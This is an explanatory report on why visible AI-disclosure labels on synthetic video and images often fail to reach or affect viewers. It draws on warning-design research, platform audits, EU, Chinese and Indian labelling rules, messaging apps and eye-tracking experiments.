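# Why disclosure labels on synthetic media may fail: what research on warnings shows

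## What are AI disclosure labels, and how do researchers judge a warning?

A disclosure label is a visible or audible notice that AI made or altered a piece of content. Social media companies attach such labels to synthetic media, meaning images, video or audio that AI has generated or materially altered. The European Union, China and India now have rules that require these labels. The wording varies by app. Lead Stories' *Yucky Videos Of Indian Street Food Stalls Taste Like Fakery* (2026), a guide from a fact-checking site, lists "Contains AI-generated media" and "AI-generated" on TikTok, "Made with AI" on X, and "AI info" on Facebook and Instagram.

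All of these labels rest on the assumption that people will judge a video better if they know where it came from. Long before generative AI existed, researchers in ergonomics, the study of how people use products and machines, tested similar assumptions about warnings on pill bottles, filing cabinets and workplace signs. Much, but not all, of what they found applies to AI labels.

AFP's *AI-generated fakes proliferate as Hurricane Melissa nears Jamaica* (2025) describes dozens of synthetic videos of the October 2025 storm, mostly on TikTok. Only some carried the label that TikTok's policy requires. Most showed the logo of Sora, OpenAI's video generator. In one, an old man shouted at the hurricane that he would not move "for a little breeze", and a viewer commented, "God please protect grandpa's home and mango tree". Jamaica's information minister, Dana Morris Dixon, told the public that she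 was in many WhatsApp groups and saw "all of these videos coming".

Someone in Kingston could save a labelled flood clip from TikTok and send it to the family group, where an uncle would see the flood but no label. AFP did not follow any single clip from a labelled post into a chat, but fact-checkers have documented parts of this route. In April 2026 a 22-second clip appeared to show the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., collapsing at a podium. The original TikTok post bore the tag "Creator labeled as AI-generated", according to VERA Files' *Video showing Marcos collapsing, being taken to hospital is FAKE* (2026). Within three days users were posting screenshots of it on Facebook, and three of those posts together drew about 15,000 reactions. Another synthetic video showed conjoined twins who had supposedly married in Egypt. Khushi Mehrotra, a fact-checker at the Indian news site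 The Quint, traced it to a channel whose description mentions "AI content", after a reader asked about the claim on The Quint's WhatsApp tipline.

The notice can also change as a clip moves between platforms. Chan and Sobhan (2025), in *Phony AI videos of Hurricane Melissa flood social media*, looked at several copies of a video of sharks in a Jamaican hotel pool. On one X copy, users had added a correction, called a community note, explaining that AI had made both the footage and the voice. A copy on Instagram had only the logo of a TikTok account, and viewers would have had to look up that account's profile to find any mention of AI.

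### Labels, metadata and watermarks

Two other kinds of marking sit behind many disclosure labels, and viewers see neither of them. Provenance metadata is machine-readable information, attached to a file, about the file's origin and edits. The main example is Content Credentials, built on an industry standard called C2PA. A watermark is a signal hidden in the content itself, in the pixels or the sound, that software can detect. Google's version is SynthID. (Journalists often call the visible Sora logo a watermark too. It works more like a disclosure label, and a weak one, since it informs only those viewers who know what Sora is.)

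Metadata and watermarks matter to viewers mainly because they can trigger a label. According to The Star's *AI videos have flooded social media. No one was ready* (2025), Sora and Google's video generator, Veo, both put a visible mark on their videos and add invisible data about their origin, partly so that platforms can detect the videos automatically. After upload, the platform's software can read the hidden data and add a visible notice. allAfrica's *Shocking lion attack turns into heartwarming hug* explains that YouTube displays "altered or synthetic content" if the uploader discloses it, if the uploader used YouTube's own AI tools, or if the file has a digital signature that reveals tampering.

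The uploader's disclosure depends on honesty, and the digital signature depends on hidden data that is often lost during upload. In a Washington Post test reproduced in the AI Incident Database, no platform kept the Content Credentials on the test video, although several of the companies involved help run the coalition behind the standard.

A single clip can carry several of these marks. Annie Lab (2026), a Hong Kong fact-checking project, examined a viral video that started on an Indonesian creator's Facebook page. The creator had labelled the post as AI-generated, the creator's name was visible in the picture, and Google's Gemini found a SynthID watermark in the video. Facebook's label is attached to the post, so copies of the video don't carry it. Copies can keep the name and the watermark, but the name does not mention AI, and people need software to detect the watermark.

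### What the law requires

Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has applied since 2 August 2026 and divides the work in much the same way. Providers, the companies that supply generative AI systems, must mark the output so that software can recognise it, which in practice means adding metadata and watermarks. Deployers, the people and organisations that use those systems, must clearly label deepfakes. They must also label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it or exercised editorial control. Systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

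A voluntary code of practice accompanies the Act. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced the final text on 10 June 2026, after six independent experts had drafted it with input from more than 180 stakeholders. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, signing creates no obligations beyond the Act and gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply. The part for deployers includes guidance on the design and placement of labels, with an optional EU icon.

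China's labelling measures took effect in September 2025 and cover both a visible notice and a mark in the file's metadata. India added a labelling duty to its rules for online intermediaries in February 2026. A visible notice on one platform may not reach viewers on another. Annie Lab's *Viral ‘new car on fire’ video during firecrackers celebration* (2026) traced footage of a burning car to Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart, where the uploader had followed the platform's rules and added an author's note that the content was AI-generated. The video then went viral on X and Instagram, where some commenters questioned the safety of the Chinese custom it appeared to show.

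The European duties fall on those who supply AI systems or use them. Someone who merely forwards a finished clip to relatives does neither.

### The C-HIP model

Even when a label is present, it may have little effect. Lead Stories' *Don't Let Fake Father-Daughter Hospital Scenes Put Your Judgment In A Coma* (2026) describes a series of synthetic videos of a father weeping beside his unconscious daughter. Most of them have the label "Contains AI-generated media", yet the comments are full of prayers. The comments don't show whether the people praying overlooked the label, misunderstood it or disbelieved it, and each problem would need a different remedy.

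Researchers who study warnings have a standard tool for separating such possibilities, the communication-human information processing model, or C-HIP. *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* (Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson, 2002) presents it as a path that starts with a source and a channel, then runs through several stages inside the receiver. One of the Melissa fakes, a video of Kingston's airport in ruins, can serve as an example if we assume it carries a label.

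The source is whoever issues the warning. An AI label might come from the person who posted the video, the platform, or the company that runs the video generator, and viewers may trust these to different degrees. The channel is how the warning is delivered, such as a line of text under the video, a logo in its corner, or a spoken sentence.

Attention is the first stage inside the receiver. The viewer has to look from the wrecked terminal to the label, and keep looking long enough to take it in. At the comprehension stage, she has to work out that "AI info" means a computer generated or altered the scene, and remember this a minute later when the subject comes up. At the stage of beliefs and attitudes, a viewer who has understood the label may still reject it, perhaps because the video fits everything else she has heard about the storm. Motivation is whether she has any reason to act on what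 she now believes, as she would if her sister were due to land in Kingston tomorrow. Behaviour is what she then does, such as calling the airline or not sharing the video.

Conzola and Wogalter (2001), in *A Communication--Human Information Processing (C--HIP) approach to warning effectiveness in the workplace*, stress that processing can stop at any of these stages. Better wording, for example, cannot help a viewer who never looked at the label. Ortiz, Resnick and Kengskool (2000), in *The effects of familiarity and risk perception on workplace warning compliance*, use a shorter version of the same idea: people must see, read, comprehend and follow a warning, and a breakdown at any step hinders the warning.

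Later stages can also feed back into earlier ones. People who think a product is hazardous are more likely to look for and read its warnings, so belief affects attention. This could work against AI labels, because a viewer who has concluded that they mostly appear on harmless clips has less reason to look for the next one. Wogalter and colleagues also describe a wider loop, in which information flows back from a product's users to those who make and distribute it. For AI labels, platforms would learn how viewers read the labels and then revise them.

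*A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop* (Cranor, 2008) extends the model from physical products to screens. It analyses how computer users respond to security communications, and adds factors that can interfere with a message before the user has processed it.

### The chain as arithmetic

The bottleneck idea has a simple mathematical form. If each stage depends on the one before, the share of viewers whom a label affects is a product of conditional probabilities:

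P(affected) = P(present) × P(noticed, if present) × P(understood, if noticed) × P(believed, if understood) × P(acted on, if believed)

The figures below are invented and only illustrate how the sum works. "Present" means that the copy the viewer sees has a label.

| Stage | Invented probability | Viewers left, of 100 | Viewers left if "noticed" rises to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 0.5 | 50 | 50 |
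| Noticed | 0.5 | 25 | 45 |
| Understood | 0.7 | 17.5 | 31.5 |
| Believed | 0.8 | 14 | 25.2 |
| Acted on | 0.5 | 7 | 12.6 |

The label affects only 7 viewers in 100, even though none of the five probabilities looks very low and four out of five people who understand the label believe it. A much more conspicuous design that raised the probability of noticing from 0.5 to 0.9 would increase the total to about 13 in 100. Even if everyone shown a labeled copy noticed the label, the total would be only 14, because half the copies would still have no label and some viewers would still be lost at the later steps.

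Labels may affect fewer viewers in a family chat. If only one forwarded copy in ten still had its label and everything else stayed the same, the original design would affect 1.4 viewers in 100 and the conspicuous one 2.5. Money spent on a better design would be mostly wasted, because most copies would no longer have the label.

This calculation is cruder than the model behind it and probably overstates the redesign's effect a little. It assumes that the other probabilities stay the same when one changes. But people who notice a label only after the platform enlarges it may be less attentive or less interested than those who would have noticed it anyway. If these extra viewers understand the label 50% of the time instead of 70%, the redesign affects 11 viewers in 100 rather than 13. The feedback loops could lower the figure further if people learn to ignore larger labels because they appear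 on every trivial clip. The calculation also leaves out everyone who draws conclusions from the absence of a label.

### Where the comparison with safety warnings is weak

C-HIP grew out of research on warnings about physical danger, and an AI label is an unusual kind of warning. Wogalter and colleagues say an effective warning has four components, each of which should be explicit: a signal word such as DANGER or CAUTION, a description of the hazard, the consequences of exposure, and instructions for avoiding it. A chemical label, for example, should state that severe lung injury can result, not just that the user could be injured, and should specify the protective equipment to wear. "AI info" has none of these components. It is a process label, which describes how the content was made. A harm label, which tells viewers that the content may mislead them, is closer to the warnings researchers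 study.

A process label seems sufficient when the whole scene is invented. Wogalter and colleagues allow designers to omit a component of a warning if the other components make it obvious, and a viewer who reads "AI-generated" under a picture of a ruined airport may need no help to conclude that the airport is still standing. The label seems less adequate for the large amount of content that is only partly AI-made. TikTok's creator tag covers both completely AI-generated content and content that AI has significantly edited, and Annie Lab noted that the Indonesian creator's label left unclear whether AI had made all of the video or only part of it. The same label can therefore appear on heavily retouched footage of a real flood and on footage of a flood that never happened.

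People also usually have much less to gain for themselves by heeding an AI label than by heeding a safety warning. A worker who ignores a warning about fumes damages his own lungs, while a viewer who ignores an AI label usually loses very little, and any harm may fall on the people she sends the video to. A hurricane is one exception, because a resident who believes a video that plays down the storm may stay home instead of evacuating.

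Safety researchers can also measure compliance, because a warning contains an instruction and they can observe whether people follow it. An AI label contains no instruction, so a viewer who reads it and forwards the video to friends as a joke has not failed to comply. The older research is therefore a better guide to whether people notice and understand an AI label than to what they do afterwards. A success rate for that later behavior means little until someone has decided what the label is for.

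### What counts as success

Legislators and platforms have at least three aims for labels: to inform people of the content's origin, to reduce false belief about the events it appears to show, and to reduce sharing. They often conflate these aims. The Commission's June announcement combines the first two when it describes the transparency rules as helping people to recognise AI content, "reducing the risk of deception and manipulation". In the same announcement, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, speaks of a "right to know". If that right is the whole purpose, a label succeeds once viewers know the origin, whatever they then believe or do.

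Each aim needs its own measurement. A researcher can test whether a label informs viewers by asking them whether AI made the video. Testing its effect on false belief requires asking whether the event took place, and testing its effect on sharing requires counting shares. With the invented figures above, the same label informs 14 viewers in 100, if informing means that they understand and accept it, and changes the behaviour of 7.

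The answers can also differ for the same person. Someone who accepts that AI made the Marcos video might still believe the text across it, which claimed that the president was gravely ill and that his staff were hiding it. The audio would even seem to support this, since it came from a genuine news report in January, when Marcos was under medical observation. The label would have informed that viewer how the video was made without correcting the false belief.

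Proposals for testing labels tend to favour one aim over the others. In *AI Disclosure Labels Risk Becoming Digital Background Noise*, Irfan (2026) argues that regulators should demand a "comprehension rate", the share of users who can explain in plain language what a label means. Irfan also wants them to demand a measure of how often labels lead people to false conclusions, such as that unlabelled content is authentic. Both measures would be more informative than checking that a label appears somewhere on the page. But a platform could do well on both even if its users forwarded labelled videos as often as before.

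## Does the label reach the person who sees the content?

An AI-generated flood video that reaches a family group chat has passed through at least a video generator, the platform where someone first posted it, and a messaging app. Any of these can drop the disclosure label or the hidden data that would have triggered one. The label can also be missing because someone skipped the disclosure box when posting the video or shared a screenshot of it.

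### Leaving the generator

Some clips are never marked. Anyone who wants to deceive can pick a tool that adds no mark, and even big companies' products may add marks in one version but not another. OpenAI promised in 2025 that every Sora video would contain Content Credentials. But The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) reported that a version of Sora for software developers added neither the credentials nor the visible logo, and that subscribers to the "pro" plan could download some videos without the logo. Other websites offered to remove the logo.

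Whether a file keeps its credentials can also depend on how the user saves it. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* describes a quick test in which Sora's download button kept the credentials, while right-clicking and choosing "Save as" produced a file without them. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *OpenAI does not appear to be applying watermarks honestly*, reports that downloads contained credentials only when they lacked the visible logo. These are small tests and they don't quite agree. If the forum post is right, an ordinary Sora download had a logo that people could see but no credentials for a platform's software to read.

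### The upload

Disclosure rules have gaps, so even uploaders who follow them can leave synthetic media unlabelled. On Facebook, Instagram and Threads, Meta requires a label on realistic AI-made video and audio, and warns of penalties for leaving it off, but does not require one on images. An uploader can therefore post a photorealistic AI-made picture of a flooded street without a label, and whether viewers see one then depends on Meta's software detecting that the image is AI-made.

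A platform's software usually looks for provenance metadata. Platforms also tend to re-encode uploads, converting each file into their own sizes and formats, and the new file contains the old metadata only if the software copies it across. Checking a platform therefore means finding out whether it reads the metadata and shows a label, and whether it leaves the metadata on the copies that users can save.

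In October 2025, The Washington Post tested whether platforms keep a video's credentials and tell viewers that it is AI-generated. Its reporters made a video with Sora, confirmed that the file's credentials included the phrase "Created using Generative AI", and posted it to eight platforms with the default settings. All eight removed the credentials, and only YouTube showed viewers a notice. The notice said "altered or synthetic content" without mentioning AI, and viewers had to click on the video's description to see it.

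A single clip isn't enough to estimate a labelling rate, and this test went beyond what Meta and Pinterest had promised, which was to label AI images but not video. TikTok and LinkedIn had said they would use Content Credentials to label AI video, but neither did so in this test.

### How many posts platforms label

Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, has run two larger audits. In the first, also in October 2025, it published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55%. TikTok labelled only videos from its in-app generator. Google and Meta regularly missed content from their own AI tools. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings and told Indicator that labelling would improve.

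Labelling has improved, though not on every platform. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports on the second audit, done in March 2026, of more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted on the same five platforms. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube roughly half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%, and was the only platform that had not raised its rate since October. Whether a file was labelled depended on the tool that made it, the platform and the device used to upload it.

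Much of the pattern comes from incompatible formats, which are described in *AI disclosure on social media* by IPTC, the body that maintains a widely used standard for photo metadata. OpenAI and Google both state in a C2PA manifest, the signed record that Content Credentials consist of, that AI made the file, but they use different versions of the specification. Meta AI puts the same statement in an ordinary photo-metadata field. Each platform checks only some of these places.

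| Maker of the image | Where the mark is | LinkedIn | Pinterest | Instagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | C2PA manifest, simpler version | Labelled | Labelled | Apparently does not read it |
| Google | C2PA manifest, more complex version | Labelled | Not labelled | Apparently does not read it |
| Meta AI | Ordinary photo-metadata field | Not labelled | Labelled | Labelled some |

This probably explains why LinkedIn and Pinterest tied. Each recognised two of the three companies' output, which comes to 67% if Indicator posted similar amounts from each company. LinkedIn would have scored 100% on a sample with no Meta AI images and zero on a sample made up entirely of them. The audit rates depend on the mix of tools tested, and the mix that people actually upload could give quite different numbers. IPTC recommends that generators write the statement in both places, which would be an easy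 fix.

The true rates may be higher or lower than the audits found. The audits relied heavily on large companies that have promised to mark their output, so including clips from tools that add no marks would lower the rates, while counting posts that honest creators label themselves would raise them. Andy Parsons of Adobe, one of the main people behind C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read the metadata but sometimes use it only internally, without showing it to users.

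For someone in a private chat, the *Post*'s other finding matters more than any of these percentages, because Indicator's rates cover labels on public posts. A platform could raise its rate to 100% and still remove the metadata from every file that users save. The messaging app would then receive no metadata on which to base a new label.

### Copying the clip

If the person in Kingston sends her uncle a link, he opens the original post and can see any label the platform shows there. If she saves the video and sends him the file, the label stays with the post, and the metadata is probably already gone. The messaging app may then compress the file again to save data, which can remove any metadata that is left.

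A screenshot or screen recording makes a new file from whatever is on the screen. It can preserve a platform's label, but only if the label was visible at that moment and nobody cropped it out. Saving or forwarding the video file would not preserve the label. Screenshots and recordings always lose the original file's metadata, because the phone records the picture and never opens that file. It is fairly common for content to spread this way. The fake of President Marcos collapsing, for example, spread on Facebook partly as screenshots of a labelled TikTok post.

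A hypothetical example shows how much it matters whether people share a link or the file itself. Suppose a platform labels 67% of AI posts, the best rate in March 2026, and one person in five shares the link while the rest send the file. Then about 13 in 100 recipients could see the platform's label (0.67 × 0.2). Even if the platform labelled every AI post, only 20 in 100 could see it.

Annie Lab's discovery of SynthID in the Indonesian creator's viral video suggests that watermarks survive copying better than metadata does. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, removed the visible watermark from five images made with Google's Nano Banana Pro and asked Google's Gemini chatbot about them. Gemini identified all five as AI-generated. This is encouraging, but the sample is very small, and removing a logo from a corner alters an image much less than compressing it several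 times or filming one phone's screen with another phone.

A surviving watermark also helps only people who have a detector. In October 2025 the public could not use OpenAI's detector for Sora videos. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act and the California AI Transparency Act have both required companies that make generative tools to offer the public a way to check whether content came from those tools. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* describes a census that the publication carried out that month with the human rights organisation WITNESS. Of thirteen large providers, seven did not appear to have a dedicated public detector. Of the other six, only one had a detector that recognised every test image made with the company's own tool.

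The laws require each company to detect its own output, but the uncle doesn't know which generator made the flood clip. He might have to try several detectors, since a negative result from Google's wouldn't show whether the clip was made with OpenAI's. He would also have to suspect the clip before he thought to check it.

Putting the label into the picture would avoid much of this. According to Munch (2026), in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, deployers who sign the EU's code commit to embedding the label directly in the content, unless they can use an overlay in the user interface instead. The platform draws the overlay on top of the video, so a saved copy doesn't include it. The exception therefore removes the main advantage of embedding on the platforms where most clips start. Embedded labels can also be removed, as some websites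 do with Sora's logo.

### What messaging apps show

WhatsApp and Google Messages both introduced AI disclosures in the late summer of 2026, and the two features work very differently.

WhatsApp's AI label is for channels, the public feeds that news organisations, public figures and others use to post updates to followers. *WhatsApp is rolling out AI content label for channels on Android* (2026), from WABetaInfo, a site that tracks the app's test versions, describes how it works. A channel's admin presses and holds an update and chooses "Add AI content label". A small "AI content" tag then appears in the bottom left corner of the message, near the view count and the time, and followers see it without tapping anything. The admin cannot remove it. WhatsApp may also detect AI content and add the tag automatically.

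WhatsApp's definition of AI content covers media made or edited with any company's AI tools, and WABetaInfo reads it as including even minor AI retouching. WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp is testing an AI content label for channels* suggests that admins may not have to label text drafted with AI help. In some countries admins see a notice that they are required to label AI content, but WhatsApp has not said which countries.

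At the end of August 2026, WhatsApp's AI content label was available to some people testing the Android and iPhone apps. WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp launches AI content label for channels on iOS* (2026) adds that some users of the regular iPhone app may have had it too. WhatsApp had not announced a general release date, and on 6 September The News International's *WhatsApp tests AI content labels, unofficial app warnings* (2026) still listed the label among the features in testing.

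It is unclear whether the tag stays on an update that a follower forwards to a private chat. The Android report says the tag is visible to everyone who sees the update, which might include someone who receives a forwarded copy. But the rest of WABetaInfo's description concerns followers who open the channel, and it does not mention forwarding.

WhatsApp could probably keep the "AI content" tag on channel posts when people forward them to private chats. In a statement reproduced in Mozilla Foundation's *WhatsApp responds to our elections questions*, the company said that it already marks forwarded copies as having come from a channel. Keeping the tag would help only with posts that began in a channel and were forwarded within WhatsApp. A clip saved from TikTok and sent to a family group would still arrive without one.

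Sood (2026), in *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos*, explains that the Google Messages Android app can now display the Content Credentials of files sent in private chats. To see them, the recipient presses and holds the message, taps "Info" and scrolls down to "How this was made". That section may show that a camera captured the picture, or that someone edited it with AI tools or with other tools. If the record shows an edit but not the type of tool, the app displays the wording "may have been edited by AI tools". The feature covers photos, video and audio, but it isn't available in the web version.

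The section does not appear if the file has no compatible credentials. This will usually be the case for clips that have been on a public platform, because all eight platforms in the *Post*'s test removed the credentials. The feature should work best when a friend sends a picture straight from a camera or generator that attaches credentials, provided nothing strips them on the way. But that is also when the recipient can most easily ask the friend where the picture came from. The uncle could follow all the steps correctly and still find nothing for the flood clip from TikTok.

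### What encryption prevents

Companies that run messaging apps often point out that they can't see what their users send. WhatsApp told Mozilla Foundation this when explaining why its forwarding limits apply to all forwarded messages, including harmless ones. With end-to-end encryption, the sender's phone scrambles the message and only the recipient's phone can unscramble it. WhatsApp's servers can't read the messages they pass along, so they can't check a video for metadata or run a watermark detector on it, as TikTok's servers can with an upload. Channels, by contrast, are open feeds, which is presumably why WhatsApp can offer automatic labelling there.

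Encryption protects a message only in transit. The recipient's phone has to decrypt a video to play it, which gives the app the complete file. The app can then read any metadata and show a label without sending anything to the company. The sender's phone has the unencrypted file too, so it could do the same and tell her that the video is AI-generated before she forwards it.

Google already offers Android users alerts about incoming messages that resemble known attempts to steal personal information. The phone does all the processing, and Google receives the text only if the user chooses to report the message. An AI label could work the same way. People who object to scanning private messages mostly worry that an app will report what it finds to a company or a government, and a label that appears only on the recipient's screen doesn't require reporting anything.

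Detecting watermarks on a phone is harder than reading metadata, but it is the check that would matter for clips that come from public platforms. A messaging app would need a detector for each major generator, supplied by the company that makes it. Those companies have some reason to refuse, because attackers could study a detector that runs on every phone and change a video little by little until the detector no longer finds the watermark. Video detection would also use some battery and processing time. And if the detectors that companies run on their own servers still miss some of their own images, smaller versions for phones may well miss more. None of these problems comes from encryption. An app maker who says that encryption makes AI labels impossible in private chats is wrong about metadata and probably wrong about watermarks.

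### Whether the law applies to someone who forwards a clip

The EU's disclosure duties don't cover people who merely forward a clip, or many of the people who make one. Article 3 of the AI Act defines a deployer as a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, except in the course of a personal, non-professional activity. A teenager who generates a video of the local bridge collapsing, as a joke for some cousins, therefore has no duty under Article 50 to label it. A creator who earns a living from such videos on TikTok would find it much harder to call the activity personal.

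If the joke spreads beyond the cousins' chat and people believe it, Article 50 does not require anyone who passes it on to add a label or keep an existing one.

EU law treats WhatsApp's channels more like social media. Bloomberg Law's *WhatsApp ‘Channels’ Fall Under EU Content Law Hated by Trump* (2026) reported that the Commission designated them a "Very Large Online Platform" in January 2026 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The designation brings stricter duties on content moderation and transparency for the open channels, but doesn't cover private chats.

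India's rules place their duties on online services. Large social media platforms must ask users to declare whether an upload is synthetic, take technical steps to check the answer, and make sure synthetic content has a label. The rules refer to content that users display, upload or publish, which fits a public post better than a message to relatives. Even if the rules did cover private messages, the platform would still be responsible for the label.

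China's measures come closest to regulating ordinary users. People who publish synthetic content through an online service must declare it and use the service's labelling function. Unlike the EU's rule, this duty has no exception for amateurs, but it applies only to publishing, so it probably does not cover a video sent to one's parents. A separate provision forbids any organisation or individual from maliciously deleting, altering, forging or concealing a label. That could apply to someone who crops out the label to fool people before forwarding a clip, but it would not apply to a relative who forwards a copy that has already lost its label.

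## Do people notice the label?

If someone sends the uncle a link to the flood video instead of the file, the post he opens may still have its label. But he may not notice it, because he tapped the link to see a flood, the video starts at once, and the label is a few small words near the edge of the screen.

A warning has to draw people's attention away from what they are doing, then hold it long enough for them to read the warning. A bright border helps attract attention but won't keep people reading a dense paragraph. A label as short as "AI info" takes a fraction of a second to read, so when it fails, it will mostly be because nobody looked at it. A panel that lists every edit to a picture can also fail because people stop reading halfway through.

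### What makes a warning stand out

Salience is how strongly a label stands out. The review by Wogalter and colleagues lists features that increase it: large bold print, high contrast, colour, borders, pictorial symbols, and effects such as flashing lights. In the experiments they cite, people noticed red warnings more than black ones, and passers-by were more likely to look at signs with thick, colourful borders than at similar signs with thin borders or none.

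These features work only by contrast. A red tag that stands out on a white pill bottle could disappear against footage of a burning car. People found warnings on bottles fastest when they were printed horizontally on the front label. Clutter also slows people down, and a phone showing a short video is at least as cluttered as a bottle, with a username, a caption, a column of buttons and often the creator's own text across the picture. Even the sparkle, the usual symbol for AI, may not stand out. *New EU Guidelines For AI Labelling* (Friedman, 2026) shows a grid of mobile apps that all have sparkles in their icons, so a small sparkle beside a post could easily look like decoration.

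People notice what their task makes them look at, so a warning's position and timing matter. Warnings work best close to the hazard in both time and space. In one experiment that Wogalter and colleagues cite, 98% of participants noticed a warning on a file cabinet they had to use. Making people move a warning before they can use a product also improves noticing, memory and compliance. Someone watching a video is looking at the picture and has no such reason to look at the caption.

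People can hear a warning while looking elsewhere, and adding a voice warning has strongly increased compliance. But people who watch with the sound off won't hear a spoken AI label.

### Warnings that interrupt

A passive notice lets people carry on with what they were doing, while an active warning stops them until they respond. The best-known comparison of the two is *You've Been Warned* (Egelman, Cranor and Hong, 2008), a study of web browser warnings. The researchers sent 60 people simulated phishing emails, which link to fake websites that collect personal details, and 97% fell for at least one. Some participants then saw an active warning that blocked the fake site until they chose what to do, and 79% of them heeded it. Others saw a passive warning that let them go on using the site, and only one of them heeded it.

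The difference is very large, but noticing explains only part of it. The researchers counted who heeded the warning, and some people may have seen the passive one and ignored it. The active warning also made the safe choice easy, because anyone who gave up and closed the page was protected even without reading it.

Almost all AI labels are passive. If platforms instead put a screen in front of each synthetic video that viewers had to tap away, many more viewers would probably notice it. But these screens would also appear on vast numbers of harmless clips, whereas phishing warnings are rare and usually right about the danger. Someone who scrolled past 100 synthetic clips a day and took three seconds to dismiss each screen would spend five minutes a day doing so, mostly for cartoons and cat videos, and would probably soon stop reading the screens.

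### Where the labels are now

In *Labeling Synthetic Content*, Gamage, Sewwandi and colleagues (2025) compared how several organisations displayed AI labels around the time of the paper's 2024 experiment. The BBC and CNN put warnings over the picture itself. Instagram put its label above the picture, and TikTok put one on the picture without obscuring it. The broadcasters could be blunt, presumably because they were showing fakes to expose them.

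Some labels are placed where people are much less likely to notice them. WhatsApp's tag for channels is beside the view count and the time, which people rarely look at closely. The notice that The Washington Post found on YouTube was hidden in the video's description, and Google Messages shows its label only after a long press. Viewers can't see a label behind a tap until they tap, and those who go looking for it are probably suspicious already.

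The EU's code of practice sets a higher standard. According to Munch, companies that sign it commit to positioning labels so that people notice them immediately "under normal conditions". Under the European Commission's guidance on its optional icons, people must be able to perceive the icon by the time they first encounter the content. The icon should be clearly visible, with nothing covering it, and if it appears only briefly, it should stay up long enough for people with cognitive difficulties to read it.

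According to Dignited's *EU AI Act Now Requires Visible Labels on Deepfakes and AI-Generated Content*, the code also suggests putting the label in the top-right corner of images and video, and a video's label has to reappear after advertising breaks. eWeek's *EU Sets Rules Roadmap for Deepfake, AI Content Labels* describes the repetition more loosely, as "at intervals". Audio needs a spoken disclaimer, with reminders in longer recordings.

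PPC Land's *EU publishes free AI labelling icons ahead of August 2026 deadline* (2026) quotes product manager Gianna Brachetti-Truskawa, who concludes that a notice in the footer of a text does not count as disclosure at first exposure. By the same reasoning, a notice in a video description that viewers must expand would not count either.

Most of this fits the research on warnings well, but the Commission offers its icons in half-transparent versions, whose lower contrast makes them even harder to see against a moving background. The top-right corner is also risky for creators who embed the label in the video, because each app places its own buttons over the picture differently and may cover the label. When the Commission tested the icons on users, they performed better on every measure with a text label beside them.

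### What the experiments on AI labels measured

Gamage and colleagues tested ten label designs on 911 people recruited online in August 2024. Each person saw eight images in a frame that resembled a Facebook or Instagram post. Four images were real and four were AI-made or edited. Half of the eight were political and half were entertainment. A control group saw no labels, and everyone else saw one of the ten designs on all eight images, including the real ones. The designs differed in tone, icon and colour, position, and amount of detail.

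Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to believe that AI had created or significantly altered each image. All ten label designs raised this rating. A plain "Made with AI" at the bottom of the image raised it most, to an average of 3.5, a little under half a standard deviation above the control group. The same words with a diamond-shaped icon raised it to 3.46. Labels with the word "Deepfake", some of which had red warning icons, raised it less, and comments suggest that some people weren't sure the word meant AI. Overall, the choice of design explained only about 0.6% of the variation in ratings.

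Participants trusted a detailed Content Credentials panel most (3.44 out of 5), but it was one of the weaker designs at convincing them that AI was involved. One person complained that it had so much information that "it was easy to ignore". Labels did not significantly change how likely people said they were to like, comment on or share the images, but with only 81 people in the control group, the experiment could have missed a small effect.

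None of these results shows how many people noticed the labels. The survey checked whether participants had noted what the label said, and the researchers removed those who answered wrongly. At most 89 of the original 1,000 respondents can have failed this check, because the researchers also removed incomplete responses. They didn't need to tell anyone to look for a label, because the survey kept asking the labelled groups whether they trusted it. This also explains how a modest "Made with AI" label could beat a red warning. Once everyone has noticed the label, making it more prominent has no further effect, and the wording decides the result. In a feed, more people might still notice the red warning.

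Eye-tracking should be a better way to study attention. Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026), in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, showed 30 people 240 faces for four seconds each. Half the faces were AI-generated and half were photographs of real people. A third of all the faces had no label, and the rest had "Made with AI" or "Made by a human" in the bottom-right corner, far enough from the centre that people had to move their eyes to read it. Half the labels were false.

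Labels changed how people looked at the faces. Fixations, which are pauses of the eyes on one spot, were about 5% shorter when a label was present. Labels also increased the number of fixations by about 4% on AI-generated faces but hardly at all on real ones. They did not clearly change the total viewing time or the time before the first fixation. The researchers counted fixations anywhere on the image, so the time before the first fixation does not show how soon, or whether, people looked at the label.

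The same study used EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Between 200 and 350 milliseconds after a face appeared, the N2 response was slightly larger if the face had a label. Between 300 and 500 milliseconds, the P3 response was slightly larger if the label was false. Mitrevska and colleagues suggest that people registered the label first and then compared it with the face. This is possible, but the evidence is weak. The 95% intervals for both differences include zero, and half a second is very little time to look at the corner, read the label and compare it with the face. A later response linked to emotion, the late positive potential, did not change.

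The participants also had a good reason to look at the labels. After seeing each face, they had to judge whether AI had made it, and the label offered an answer.

Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces*, studied disclosures on news articles that AI had edited or partly written. Although it used text rather than synthetic media, this study comes closest of the three to measuring whether people notice a disclosure. The researchers recruited 40 people on a research campus, put the disclosure at the top of each article and told participants to read it first. Six of the 40 still said afterwards that they had not noticed or read it in at least one session. The researchers excluded these six because they wanted to find out how a disclosure affects people who read it.

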